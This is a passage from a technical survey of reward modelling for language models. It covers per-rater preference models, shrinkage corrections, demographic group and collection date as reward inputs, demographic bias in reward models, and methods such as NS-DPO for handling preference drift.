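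μ = Σᵢ (μᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σᵢ (1 / σᵢ²) and σ² = 1 / Σᵢ (1 / σᵢ²)

so the more certain comparisons count for more. Each shared function also has a bell curve in the same space, and a rater's weight on a function is larger the closer the two curves are. During training, the model discounts a predicted reward difference when the functions that matter to the rater disagree about it. In the painkiller example, the rater with weights (0.85, 0.15) has a difference of 1.4, but one function favours the cautious answer by 2 and the other favours the blunt answer by 2. The discount lowers the difference to about 1.04 and the predicted chance of choosing the cautious answer from 80% to 74%.

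This discount is an imperfect measure of uncertainty about the rater because it depends on how the weights are spread. A rater who has shown over hundreds of comparisons that they value both caution and directness gets the same discount as one whose weights are even because there is little data on them.

The method's accuracy on new raters was 95.1% for the most diverse PersonalLLM raters, 62.4% for TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training rater, and 61.6% for PRISM. This was 4.6 points better than the pooled model for PersonalLLM's simulated raters and 1 to 2 points better for the real people in the other two datasets. On PRISM, the predicted probabilities improved more than the accuracy did, with the average gap between predicted and actual choice rates falling from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. On the larger TL;DR setting, that gap rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2.

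None of this handles a rater whose values change. In the formula for σ², every additional comparison narrows the distribution, even when the comparisons conflict. If a rater's preferences reversed between waves, the model would blend old and new views, as a fixed jury vector does, and its distribution would be narrower than one based on either wave alone. Lee and colleagues leave adaptation to evolving preferences for future work.

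### Shrinking each rater towards the average

Shrinkage is a simpler way to deal with scarce data. It pulls the estimate for each rater towards the population average, more strongly when the rater has given less data. Statisticians have used it for decades. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies it to ratings from 0 to 100, where people differ in how generous they are and how much of the scale they use.

The method leaves the pooled reward model alone and adds a correction for each rater. If the pooled model gives a response the reward r, rater n's score is

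s = αₙ r + βₙ + error

The slope αₙ says how many points on the rater's scale one unit of reward is worth, and the offset βₙ is the rater's general level. The rewards are centred for each rater, so the offset is just that person's average score. The method first fits both numbers to each rater separately by ordinary least squares. It then replaces the separate estimate of the slope with a blend:

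shrunk slope = ω × (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω) × (population slope), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here V is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate (unrelated to the shared functions above), and τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters. The method estimates τ² as the variance of the fitted slopes minus the part due to sampling noise. It treats the offset the same way, with its own τ² and V.

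In Raj's estimates for PRISM, the offsets have τ² = 115.7, and individual scores scatter around the fit with a standard deviation of 23.5. Suppose the population average is 60 and a rater's own average is 40. With six ratings, V = 23.5² / 6 ≈ 92, so ω = 115.7 / (115.7 + 92) ≈ 0.56 and the shrunk offset is 0.56 × 40 + 0.44 × 60 ≈ 49. With 50 ratings, V falls to about 11, ω rises to 0.91, and the shrunk offset is about 42. The rater's own average gets more weight with 50 ratings because chance is likely to explain less of its distance from the population average.

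Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings held out from the fit. Errors are root mean squared, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Correction | Error |
|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate slope and offset, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Fitting a separate correction for each rater, with shrinkage, reduced the error by 8.6% relative to the pooled correction. Shrinkage contributed 0.4 points of that reduction, and the rest came from treating raters separately. Shrinkage matters more for raters with little data. Without it, a separate correction needs 20 ratings from a rater to match the pooled one. With it, the separate correction is better from five ratings, though still worse at about three.

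The improvement is smaller in harder tests. It was 7.6% when the model predicted each rater's later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.9% when it predicted ratings from a held-out conversation. P-GenRM, a competing method that sorts raters into learned types, achieved 8.1% on the conversation test. Shrinkage can also make predictions worse for unusual raters, since it pulls people with few ratings towards a norm that may not fit them. Raj reports that the method helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%, and recommends a separate check on minority raters.

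The method increased the error on two base models, but only in a test that did not treat people as the raters. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five quality attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to score coherence, the correction reduced the error on coherence by 42% on Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% on Llama-3-8B and by 110% on Yi-1.5-34B. The result on Mistral-Small was inconclusive. The Llama and Yi reward models gave almost the same score to every response, which leaves little variation from which to estimate a slope. With human raters, in PRISM and in a dataset of harm ratings called PluriHarms, the method reduced the error on all three base models that Raj tried, including a smaller Llama model.

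On MultiPref, where raters choose from five ordered grades of preference, Raj's formula predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve around the fitted line, and five-grade answers do not.

### Using a scale differently and preferring something different

PEBS improves predicted scores without changing which response it predicts a rater will prefer. Raj proves that when the slope αₙ is positive, αₙ r₁ + βₙ is greater than αₙ r₂ + βₙ exactly when r₁ is greater than r₂. Pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the response that the rater chose, therefore doesn't change. On PRISM it was 68.34% both before and after shrinkage. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, which the proof doesn't cover, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy.

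The offset cancels when two answers are compared, leaving σ(αₙ(r₁ − r₂)), so the slope has the same role as a rater's reliability β in the amended pooled model. Raj found that the correction improved the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out choices by 5.7%. But unlike a low-rank model's weights, a positive slope can't reverse the order of the cautious and blunt answers.

The distinction is useful when average ratings shift between waves. Suppose the same answers average 70 in the first wave and 60 in the second. The new raters may be harsher, or the old ones may have become stricter. New offsets can account for either change without altering anyone's ranking of the answers. But if raters who used to rate the cautious answer above the blunt one now do the opposite, offsets and positive slopes cannot explain the change. A developer who collects only ratings should check whether the rankings have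 changed before concluding that preferences have changed.

Raj also tested whether demographic groups could replace the individual corrections. An analysis of variance compared the fitted slopes and offsets of PRISM raters across six characteristics: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After adjustment for the number of tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained statistically significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Knowing a rater's group would therefore barely help predict how harshly that person marks. Groups could still differ in which answers they prefer, because slopes and offsets carry almost no information about that.

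## Demographic group as an input

Most deployment users have no rater vector, but they all have an age, a gender and a country. A reward model that takes demographic group as an input can therefore score responses for a person who has given no judgements (a cold start). This works only if people in the same group have similar preferences, and Raj's analysis of how harshly people mark does not establish whether they do.

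Data that could settle this is scarce. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses groups to weight PRISM's labels, not as an input to the model, and notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographics as detailed as PRISM's. Much of the evidence therefore comes from ratings of toxicity, politeness and similar qualities.

### From attributes to a reward

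The simplest method is to add the rater's attributes to the model's input text, for example by stating above a comment that the rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. A language model can respond to such a line without further training, but it then relies on its existing associations with those words. Jury learning instead gives each group a randomly initialized embedding, so all the information in the embedding about that group comes from labels.

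Xu and colleagues use groups to help decide which part of the network makes the prediction. Their model joins the text, rater and group embeddings into one vector z and passes it to small networks called experts. A gate computes a weight for each expert, p = softmax(Wz + b), and keeps the two or three experts with the largest weights. The prediction comes from the weighted sum of their outputs, Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ(z). There are as many experts as demographic groups, but nobody assigns experts to groups by hand. Extra terms in the loss push the experts to differ from one another and the gate to route each group differently.

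Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, propose a reward that is easier to inspect. Let g be a list of the rater's attributes, and φ(x, y) a list of features that a language model computes from the prompt and response. The reward is bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two lists:

r_g(x, y) = gᵀ Θ φ(x, y) = Σₐ Σⱼ gₐ Θₐⱼ φⱼ(x, y)

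The learned number Θₐⱼ is how much attribute a raises or lowers the value of feature j. Because the attributes multiply the response features, they don't cancel when the model compares two answers.

In the painkiller example, let g be (1, 0) for group A and (0, 1) for group B. If the rows of Θ are the earlier weights on caution and directness, (0.85, 0.15) and (0.4, 0.6), the model reproduces the two groups' rates. Here Θ stores one reward function per group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) similarly uses country-specific reward models. When g lists several attributes, their effects add up. The model then treats an older woman as the sum of "older" and "woman", so a taste specific to older women needs its own entry in g.

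With 20 attributes and 4,096 features, Θ has 81,920 entries. Lee, Sun and Liu reduce this by requiring Θ = UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns each. With k = 3, that leaves 12,348 numbers to learn. The product gᵀU is a rater vector like those in the low-rank models above, except that the model computes it from attributes instead of fitting it to the person's comparisons. It can therefore be computed for someone who has never labelled anything, but it is identical for any two people with the same attributes. With k = 1, there is one shared ranking, and attributes can only reverse it or change how strongly a rater follows it. Liu and colleagues describe related models in which a rater's reliability β depends on background.

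Lee, Sun and Liu tested their method in their own simulations and on PersonalLLM's simulated raters. In both, it came closer to the best achievable reward than the existing methods they compared it with. These tests don't show whether real people's attributes predict their preferences.

### Known raters and new raters

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of demographic group as an input. It combines five datasets, which together contain 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters in the United States. Each dataset records each rater's identity, age, gender, race and education.

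| Task | Texts | Raters | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with a scoring head like those in reward models, to predict the label that a particular rater gave a text. The input was the text alone, the text with the four attributes, the text with the rater's ID number, or the text with both. The team scored the predictions by macro-averaged F1, which gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, and averaged the scores over 30 training runs.

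They split the data in two ways. In the first split, the model was tested on new texts labelled by raters it had already seen. Adding attributes improved predictions on all five tasks, and adding the rater's identity improved them much more. Once the model had the identity, attributes added nothing substantial. In the second split, the model was tested on new raters, and attributes, identities and the combination all performed about the same as the text alone. Identities were not expected to help there, since a number the model has never seen carries no information, but the result for attributes is surprising because a real link between, say, age and offence should carry over to other people of the same age.

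Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using rare combinations of attributes to identify individual raters. They split the known raters into those whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set and those who shared one of the most common combinations. Including attributes helped most for raters with unique combinations. It brought no consistent or substantial gain for raters with common combinations, where a demographic pattern should show up most clearly.

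Unique combinations are common. Xu and colleagues count 177 combinations among the 262 offensiveness raters when occupation is included, or about 1.5 raters per combination. If the only Asian woman over 60 with a doctorate is lenient, the model can learn to associate that description with leniency. When the vendor replaces her with another woman who fits the description, the model will predict lenient ratings from her replacement too. If a developer tested only on known raters, the group input would appear useful but fail in the next wave.

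The study is limited as evidence about reward models because it covers only four attributes and uses ratings, which, unlike comparisons, reflect how harsh a rater is. The advantage of using rater identity over attributes could therefore be smaller in preference data. A smaller set of runs with Mistral 7B showed the same pattern as the Llama runs.

### From group averages to individuals

In social science, the ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from a pattern in group averages. Orlikowski and other researchers applied the term to rater models in 2023, after finding that demographics did not improve predictions when the model already had each rater's identity as an input.

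Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and each rater either always or never chooses the cautious answer. In A, 80% of raters always choose it, and in B, 40% do. Overall, 60% of raters choose it, so the variance of individual rates is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance between groups is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, and the variance within them is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.20. Group membership therefore accounts for only a sixth of the variance, even though the groups' rates differ by 40 percentage points.

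A model that isn't given the rater's group predicts caution for everybody and is right 60% of the time. A model given the group predicts caution for A and bluntness for B and is right 70% of the time. A model given each rater's earlier choices on the question is always right. The group model typically errs by giving the cautious answer to a member of A who dislikes caution, because most members of A prefer it.

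The same averages would also arise if every member of A chose caution 80% of the time and every member of B chose it 40% of the time. Members of the same group would then not differ from one another, and knowing a rater's identity would not improve predictions beyond knowing their group. Researchers need repeated labels from the same people to tell the two cases apart, because the group averages are identical. Where they have such labels, they tend to find large differences within groups, as in the jury learning data.

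The averages are still correct, since in both cases a large random panel from group A would choose caution about 80% of the time. A group input can be good enough to predict a panel's vote but still serve an individual member poorly.

### Where group inputs have helped

Some studies do find that group inputs help. Xu and colleagues' experts had the lowest error for every demographic group on the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues used. They also did best for most groups on ratings of offensiveness and of how doctors talk to patients. On chatbot safety, where demographic attributes predict ratings only weakly, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

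The experts also receive a rater embedding, so the gains on datasets with mostly familiar raters may come as much from rater identity as from demographic groups. The toxicity result is stronger evidence for a group effect because rater overlap was low there. The model gives every unseen rater the same default embedding, so it could tell those raters apart only by their groups. However, the main results don't separate new raters from known ones, so the size of the group effect remains uncertain.

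Fleisig and colleagues had earlier found, using the same ratings, that descriptions of the rater helped and identifiers did not, which supports the same conclusion. But each identifier stood for one distinct set of answers, so a full description could also identify a rater. The result is therefore weaker evidence that descriptions work for new raters.

Both favourable results depend on a dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues did not use. Xu and colleagues count 213 labels in it for each combination of attributes, compared with 44 in the politeness data. It also records politics and LGBTQ status, which may affect how someone judges an insult more than education does.

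Whether demographic attributes help also seems to depend on the task. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) prompted five language models with every combination of rater attributes, without any training, and measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On toxicity, four of the five models improved. Mistral 7B rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five did best with no attributes, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

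Giving a model all eight toxicity attributes was never the best choice. The comparison favours small sets, because the best pair is picked from 28 and the best triple from 56, while there is only one full set. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a longer description is better. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that an attribute's overall influence on human labels did not predict whether it would help a model.

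How the model learns about a group may also matter. *CommunityBench* (2026) reports that training a model on data from communities made it simulate people's answers more accurately than only putting their demographics in its prompt.

### Tests on preference data

Results on comparisons of chatbot answers are less encouraging. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used Llama models to predict the choices of 378 PRISM users, with and without the user's demographics in the prompt (*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*).

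| Model size | No information about the user | Demographics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| 8 billion | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| 70 billion | 54.4% | 53.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so only the smallest model clearly improved. The largest model scored higher, at 57.8%, when given examples of the user's own past choices instead. All the scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only comparisons that five AI judges strongly disagreed on. They also did not train these models on labels from each group, so the test measures what Llama already associated with the attributes.

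For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, who talked to several models without knowing which was which and rated the conversations from 0 to 100. Models prompted with the participant's demographics averaged 52. Those whose prompts also included a summary of the person's preferences averaged 59, and a model fine-tuned with a vector for each participant averaged 65. The prompted models gave shorter answers, which explains much of their disadvantage. The experiment tested the models' answers rather than a reward model. Participants also found it less acceptable for a system to infer their preferences from sources such as demographics than to ask for them.

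*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports a different problem. The researchers trained the same pooled reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the users in each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each comparison, they measured how much more often the model got the answer right when that comparison was in its training data, and looked for features that predicted this gap. Users' characteristics were only modest predictors in PRISM, but they were the second most important set of features in Community Alignment, mainly because the model did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education.

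Verhoeven and colleagues found that almost all of these less educated users came from a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had added to include more people with less education. Their English and choice of topics did not differ from other users'. The result may therefore not mean that less educated people have distinctive preferences, and a model given education as an input would attribute to education anything else that had changed by the second wave. Adding the date wouldn't necessarily help, because Lee, Sun and Liu's guarantees for the bilinear model require the attributes to vary independently enough for the data to distinguish their effects, and two inputs that nearly always change together don't.

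### Identical answers with different scores

Even without a group input, a reward model's scores can depend on the user's group, because users often mention who they are. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. For this test they used pairs where the difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

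A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored every response under both versions of the prompt. The team kept only responses without demographic words that would need swapping, so the response text was the same under both.

| | White minus Black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in reward | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Share of comparisons with a higher score under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
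| Average difference, responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Average difference, responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The overall advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts does not affect training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method the team used. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and rewards each by comparing it with the others, so an advantage shared by all of them cancels out.

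In the last two rows, the effect of changing the prompt doesn't cancel when the two responses are compared. Moving from the female to the male prompt adds 0.379 to the reward of a response written for the male prompt, but only 0.088 to one written for the female prompt. If the two responses tie under the female prompt, the one written for the male prompt leads by 0.29 under the male prompt, which gives it a 57% chance of winning in the Bradley-Terry model, up from 50%.

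Suppose the reward model slightly favours a warm tone when the prompt mentions a woman and a plain list when it mentions a man. GRPO then makes warm responses more likely for the first kind of prompt and lists more likely for the second. Each update is small, but the updates are consistent and accumulate, so the language model learns to answer the two kinds of prompt differently because this earns more reward.

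Demir and colleagues observed this over 1,000 training steps. Their starting model had been fine-tuned on conversations that never mentioned a person, and its answers to the two versions of a prompt initially earned nearly the same rewards. Ordinary GRPO raised the reward on other prompts but made the two sets of answers diverge. AI judges also rated the trained model lower on whether its advice, tone and assumptions about the user's ability were consistent across groups, and on whether it avoided irrelevant remarks about the person's background.

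A reward model conditioned on group would probably strengthen this effect, although Demir and colleagues did not test one. In the bilinear model, every difference between two rows of Θ rewards a language model for answering those two groups differently, even on prompts where the group is irrelevant. If the rows reflect a few unusual raters or a recruitment wave, the language model will tailor its answers to those accidents of sampling.

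Removing all dependence on the group would also be a mistake. Of the 2,582 prompt pairs in the full dataset, the team classed 1,737 as needing the same answer and 379 as needing different answers, for instance because a health risk differs by sex. The remaining 466 could be treated either way. The team's most successful remedy swaps the demographic words in the answers to one version of a prompt, scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, and penalises any difference between their average rewards. It slowed the drift but didn't stop it. When the team applied the penalty only to pairs that needed the same answer, the model's answers to the 379 pairs that needed different ones kept their quality.

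## Collection date as an input

The collection date is often the only extra input that a dataset offers. The dynamic Bradley-Terry model lets the reward depend on this date, t, as well as on the prompt x and the response y:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t))

In the painkiller example, this model could score the cautious answer 0.85 higher than the alternative in the first wave and equal to it in the second. It would then predict that the cautious answer is preferred 70% of the time in the first wave and 50% in the second, while a pooled model would predict 60% in both. It would make the same predictions whether the raters had changed their minds or the vendor had replaced them.

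### Feature, weight or window

A developer can give the reward model the collection date as an input, just as they might give it a rater's ID. Alternatively, they can use the date to weight the labels, so that older labels count for less in the loss while the reward remains r(x, y). The crudest weighting is a window, which gives every label after a cut-off date a weight of 1 and every label before it a weight of 0.

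Strictly speaking, a reward model is conditioned on collection date only if it takes the date as an input. A model trained with weights or a window of recent labels has no date input and gives a single set of scores, meant for the present. The same is true with a window of recent jurors, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses instead.

The choice between using date as an input and discounting or dropping old labels matters most when some preferences change and others don't. Suppose raters no longer prefer cautious medical answers but still want the same things from code. With a date feature, a model can in principle change its medical scores over time and still learn from every coding label at full weight. A discount reduces the weight of old coding labels along with the old medical ones, and a window removes both. But a model with a date feature has to learn from the data what changed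 and when, while discounting relies on the assumption that recent labels are the relevant ones.

### Borrowing from neighbouring dates

If the reward could take any value on any date, Monday's labels would not help estimate Tuesday's reward. Statisticians who use the dynamic Bradley-Terry model usually avoid this problem by assuming that scores change smoothly.

*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates sports teams' strengths at a date t in two steps. It first adds up each pair's results over all dates, giving a result less weight the further its date is from t, and then fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these weighted totals. A number called the bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall. If the bandwidth is very wide, all dates count almost equally and the model is practically static. A very narrow bandwidth makes each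 estimate depend almost entirely on results from its own date, so sampling noise looks like change. The model may then have no solution, because a team that won every match that week would need an infinite score. Including neighbouring weeks makes it more likely that the data contain a match the team lost.

*A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) combines the same smoothing with a faster ranking method based on a random walk among the items. It also works out how the estimated scores vary by chance in large samples, which it describes as an unsolved problem for maximum likelihood. A developer would want error bars like these before concluding that a score had moved between two waves.

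Sports teams play each other repeatedly, but most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison, so a reward model can't smooth each response's results over time. It has to smooth something that responses share, for instance by letting the weights on caution and directness change only slowly with the collection date t. Smoothing suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. If preferences jump overnight, perhaps because the vendor issued new instructions, a kernel spreads the jump over the weeks on either side.

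### How NS-DPO discounts old labels

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, brought the dynamic model to language models with a method called non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO). They start from r(x, y, t) but fit only its value at the present step, T. The loss is

L = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ, T) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ, T))

where tᵢ is the time step of label i and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes the pooled one. The date appears in the weight but never in the reward, so NS-DPO is a discounting method and not conditioning, despite its starting point.

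Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model it started from, and τ controls how far the two may diverge. The discount multiplies each label's term in the loss, so a developer could also apply it to an ordinary reward model. Son and colleagues keep the reference model fixed. *ATLAS* (2026) argues, for a simplified version of the problem, that a fixed reference can itself add a bias that grows as preferences drift, and proposes refreshing the reference.

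With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight every 13 or 14 steps. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. Over 100 steps with the same number of labels at each step, the weights sum to 19.9 and their squares to 10.3, so the effective sample size is about 39 steps' worth of labels.

Suppose that 70% of raters choose the cautious answer up to step 80, and 50% do from step 81 to step 100.

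| Use of the date | Estimated rate at step 100 | Steps' worth of data |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled) | 66% | 100 |
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 57% | 39 |
| Discount, γ = 0.8 | 50% | 9 |
| Window of 50 steps | 62% | 50 |
| Window of 20 steps | 50% | 20 |

This is the usual tradeoff when estimating something that changes over time. A longer history reduces sampling error but increases bias (*The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2026). The 20-step window does best here because it begins exactly when the change happened, but a developer would rarely know when that was.

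### The drift budget and the regret bound

Son and colleagues derive a value of γ from the total amount of change. Let θₜ be the list of d numbers that defines the best policy at step t. They assume that

Σₜ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ B_T

and call B_T the variation budget. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) describes it as a standard measure of how difficult a changing parameter is to track. The budget limits the total distance travelled but not the route, so preferences may creep or jump. Preferences that swing away and come back use up budget in both directions. The analysis sets

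γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT))

so a larger budget means faster forgetting.

The paper's simplest simulation has d = 8 parameters and 100 training steps. The parameters stay still for 33 steps, rotate to new values over the next 33, and then stay still again. They travel a distance of about 3.14, for which the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94 and an effective size of about 31 steps. That is about the right size, since 34 steps follow the end of the drift.

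The researchers could do this calculation only because they designed the drift themselves. *ANACONDA* (2023), a paper on learning from pairwise choices while preferences change, calls prior knowledge of the total change "a very impractical assumption". It also argues that some changes shouldn't count, such as a reversal between two options that are both far from the best. Under Son and colleagues' budget, a shift in how raters rank two bad answers can lower γ, which discards useful labels about the good ones.

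The paper's main theorem concerns regret, the gap in expected reward at step T between the best policy and the trained one. With n labels, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

For standard methods that assume fixed preferences, the upper bound on regret shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of labels. With drift, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many. The theorem covers only policies that are log-linear in a fixed set of features, and actual regret may be much lower than the bound.

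The rate of n^(−1/4) also depends on the budget B_T staying fixed as n grows. Each step supplies a limited number of labels in this analysis, so a larger n means a longer collection period. If preferences drift at a constant pace, B_T grows in proportion to n, and the bound grows as n^(1/4). The bound shrinks with more data only if the total drift grows more slowly than √n. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for preferences that settle down or change occasionally than for those that keep changing.

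### Tests on simulated drift

For their main experiments, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. One dataset used survey questions on global issues and the answers people in different countries gave. The labels came from American opinion for the first 33 steps, then from a gradually changing blend, and then from opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last 33. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries' rates differed by at least 0.2.

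NS-DPO with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 identified the preferred answer to unseen questions at step 101 more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore dates. This discount puts about 82% of the total weight on the last 33 steps and less than 3% on the first 33.

A second experiment tested sudden changes. One reward model, PairRM, labelled the pairs up to a certain step, and another, ArmoRM, labelled them afterwards. The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two models' labels differed. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points when this share was high and the change came late, but only matched it when the share was 70% or lower.

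Most of this follows from how the labels add up. The table shows what happens on the disputed pairs.

| First step with new preferences | Share of labels with new preferences | Share of weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

With the latest change, four out of five labels favour the outdated answer, so a pooled model learns that answer. The discount gives the new labels most of the weight, but only after about 14 steps of new labels. If preferences had reversed at step 91, the new labels would have had only 40% of the weight, and NS-DPO with this γ would probably have learned the old preferences too.

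In a third dataset, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO again beat the methods that ignore dates, and its lead was larger when the change was more recent. But this time the researchers calculated γ from the change point, as 1 − ln(100) / (100 − change point). For a change at step 81, γ is about 0.76, and every label from before the change has less than 1% of the newest label's weight. This weighting is close to a window that starts at the change point, which a developer wouldn't know. When the switch was gradual, NS-DPO led by over ten points, though its accuracy depended on γ.

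Discounting did little harm on a version of the second dataset with constant preferences. NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO there, presumably because 39% of 10,000 comparisons was still enough data. In the eight-parameter simulation, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. This is weak evidence that such a wide range would work for a language model, because at γ = 0.5 the effective data is three steps, or 60 comparisons, which is enough to estimate eight parameters but not many more. In the same simulation, a 33-step window eventually performed about as well as the discount but took longer to train, and larger windows did worse because they included conflicting labels.

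### What simulated drift leaves out

The blended survey data could equally represent German raters gradually replacing American ones. Son and colleagues say that the blend could stand for a demographic shift or a series of external events. Their test treats the newest labels as correct by construction, but in a real project those labels might only reflect which raters the vendor hired most recently.

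Later studies still simulate drift. *PEARL* (2026) inverts the rewards of some simulated users, either all at once or over a few rounds, and *PREFER* (2026) steadily shifts a simulated user's interest from one aspect of product reviews to another. These tests show that a method can follow a change of known size, but they do not show how large real changes are or which preferences they affect.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured real drift on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They analysed 1.26 million votes on fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes calling both answers bad, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty reduced the rise only to 1.63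 points.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, and the 95% interval for its change over the 7.4 months was −1.9 to 1.9 points. The share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by about 14 points.

One way to write this is to give each date a bar, c(t), that an answer must clear:

P(acceptable) = σ(r(x, y) − c(t))

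A model of acceptability needs a date feature here. In a comparison, c(t) cancels, so the drift would not affect a Bradley-Terry model. Discounting the old comparisons would have sacrificed data for little or no gain on this measure. The measure is coarse, though, because changes in individual pairs could offset one another, as Chen and colleagues note. Voters might therefore have come to prefer shorter answers without changing the stronger model's overall share. That share did fall by up to 9.4 points during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

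Chen and colleagues also found a practical correction for acceptability labels. They estimated each month's shift from pairs that didn't involve a given model and subtracted it from that model's results. Across 18 frequently judged models, this cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction works because the models stayed the same. Without some fixed reference, a date input would also pick up changes in what people ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the kinds of prompts on the same site shifted over the long term.

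### Writing the date into the prompt

Son and colleagues tested only one method that uses the date as a feature, tDPO, which adds the time step to each prompt and then trains with ordinary DPO. On the survey data, tDPO did not meaningfully improve on DPO without dates.

The model probably failed because it never learned to use the step number. The test was at step 101, outside the training range of steps 1 to 100, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. Preferences had been constant since step 67, so the model only had to treat step 101 like step 100.

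A bare step number has no connection with anything a language model learned in pretraining. The reward model in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) also takes a condition as text, but that text is a system prompt written for a particular kind of preference, so the model can use its ability to follow instructions. Tokenisation may add to the difficulty. *Date Fragments* (2025) shows that the tokenisers of several language models split dates into pieces, in some cases single digits. A model that receives 66 and 67 as pairs of digits is not built to treat them as adjacent points in time.

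The model also had only 10,000 comparisons, about 100 per step, from which to learn how preferences on many different issues depended on the step number, in a way that generalised to new questions. NS-DPO didn't have to learn this, because its discount already favoured the right labels. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The result is weak evidence against date features in general because it comes from one small model released in 2023, with one type of data and one way of entering the date. The wording of the date can matter. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) tested several date formats on models with one to three billion parameters. Putting the day and month before the year worked best for recalling when events happened, although the highest accuracy was only 12.3%. *Keeping in Time* (2023) trained a sentiment classifier with the year written before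 each text. Changing the year from 2018 to 2023 lowered its score for "I really do enjoy being single" from 0.510 to 0.495, a tiny change that flipped the label from positive to negative.

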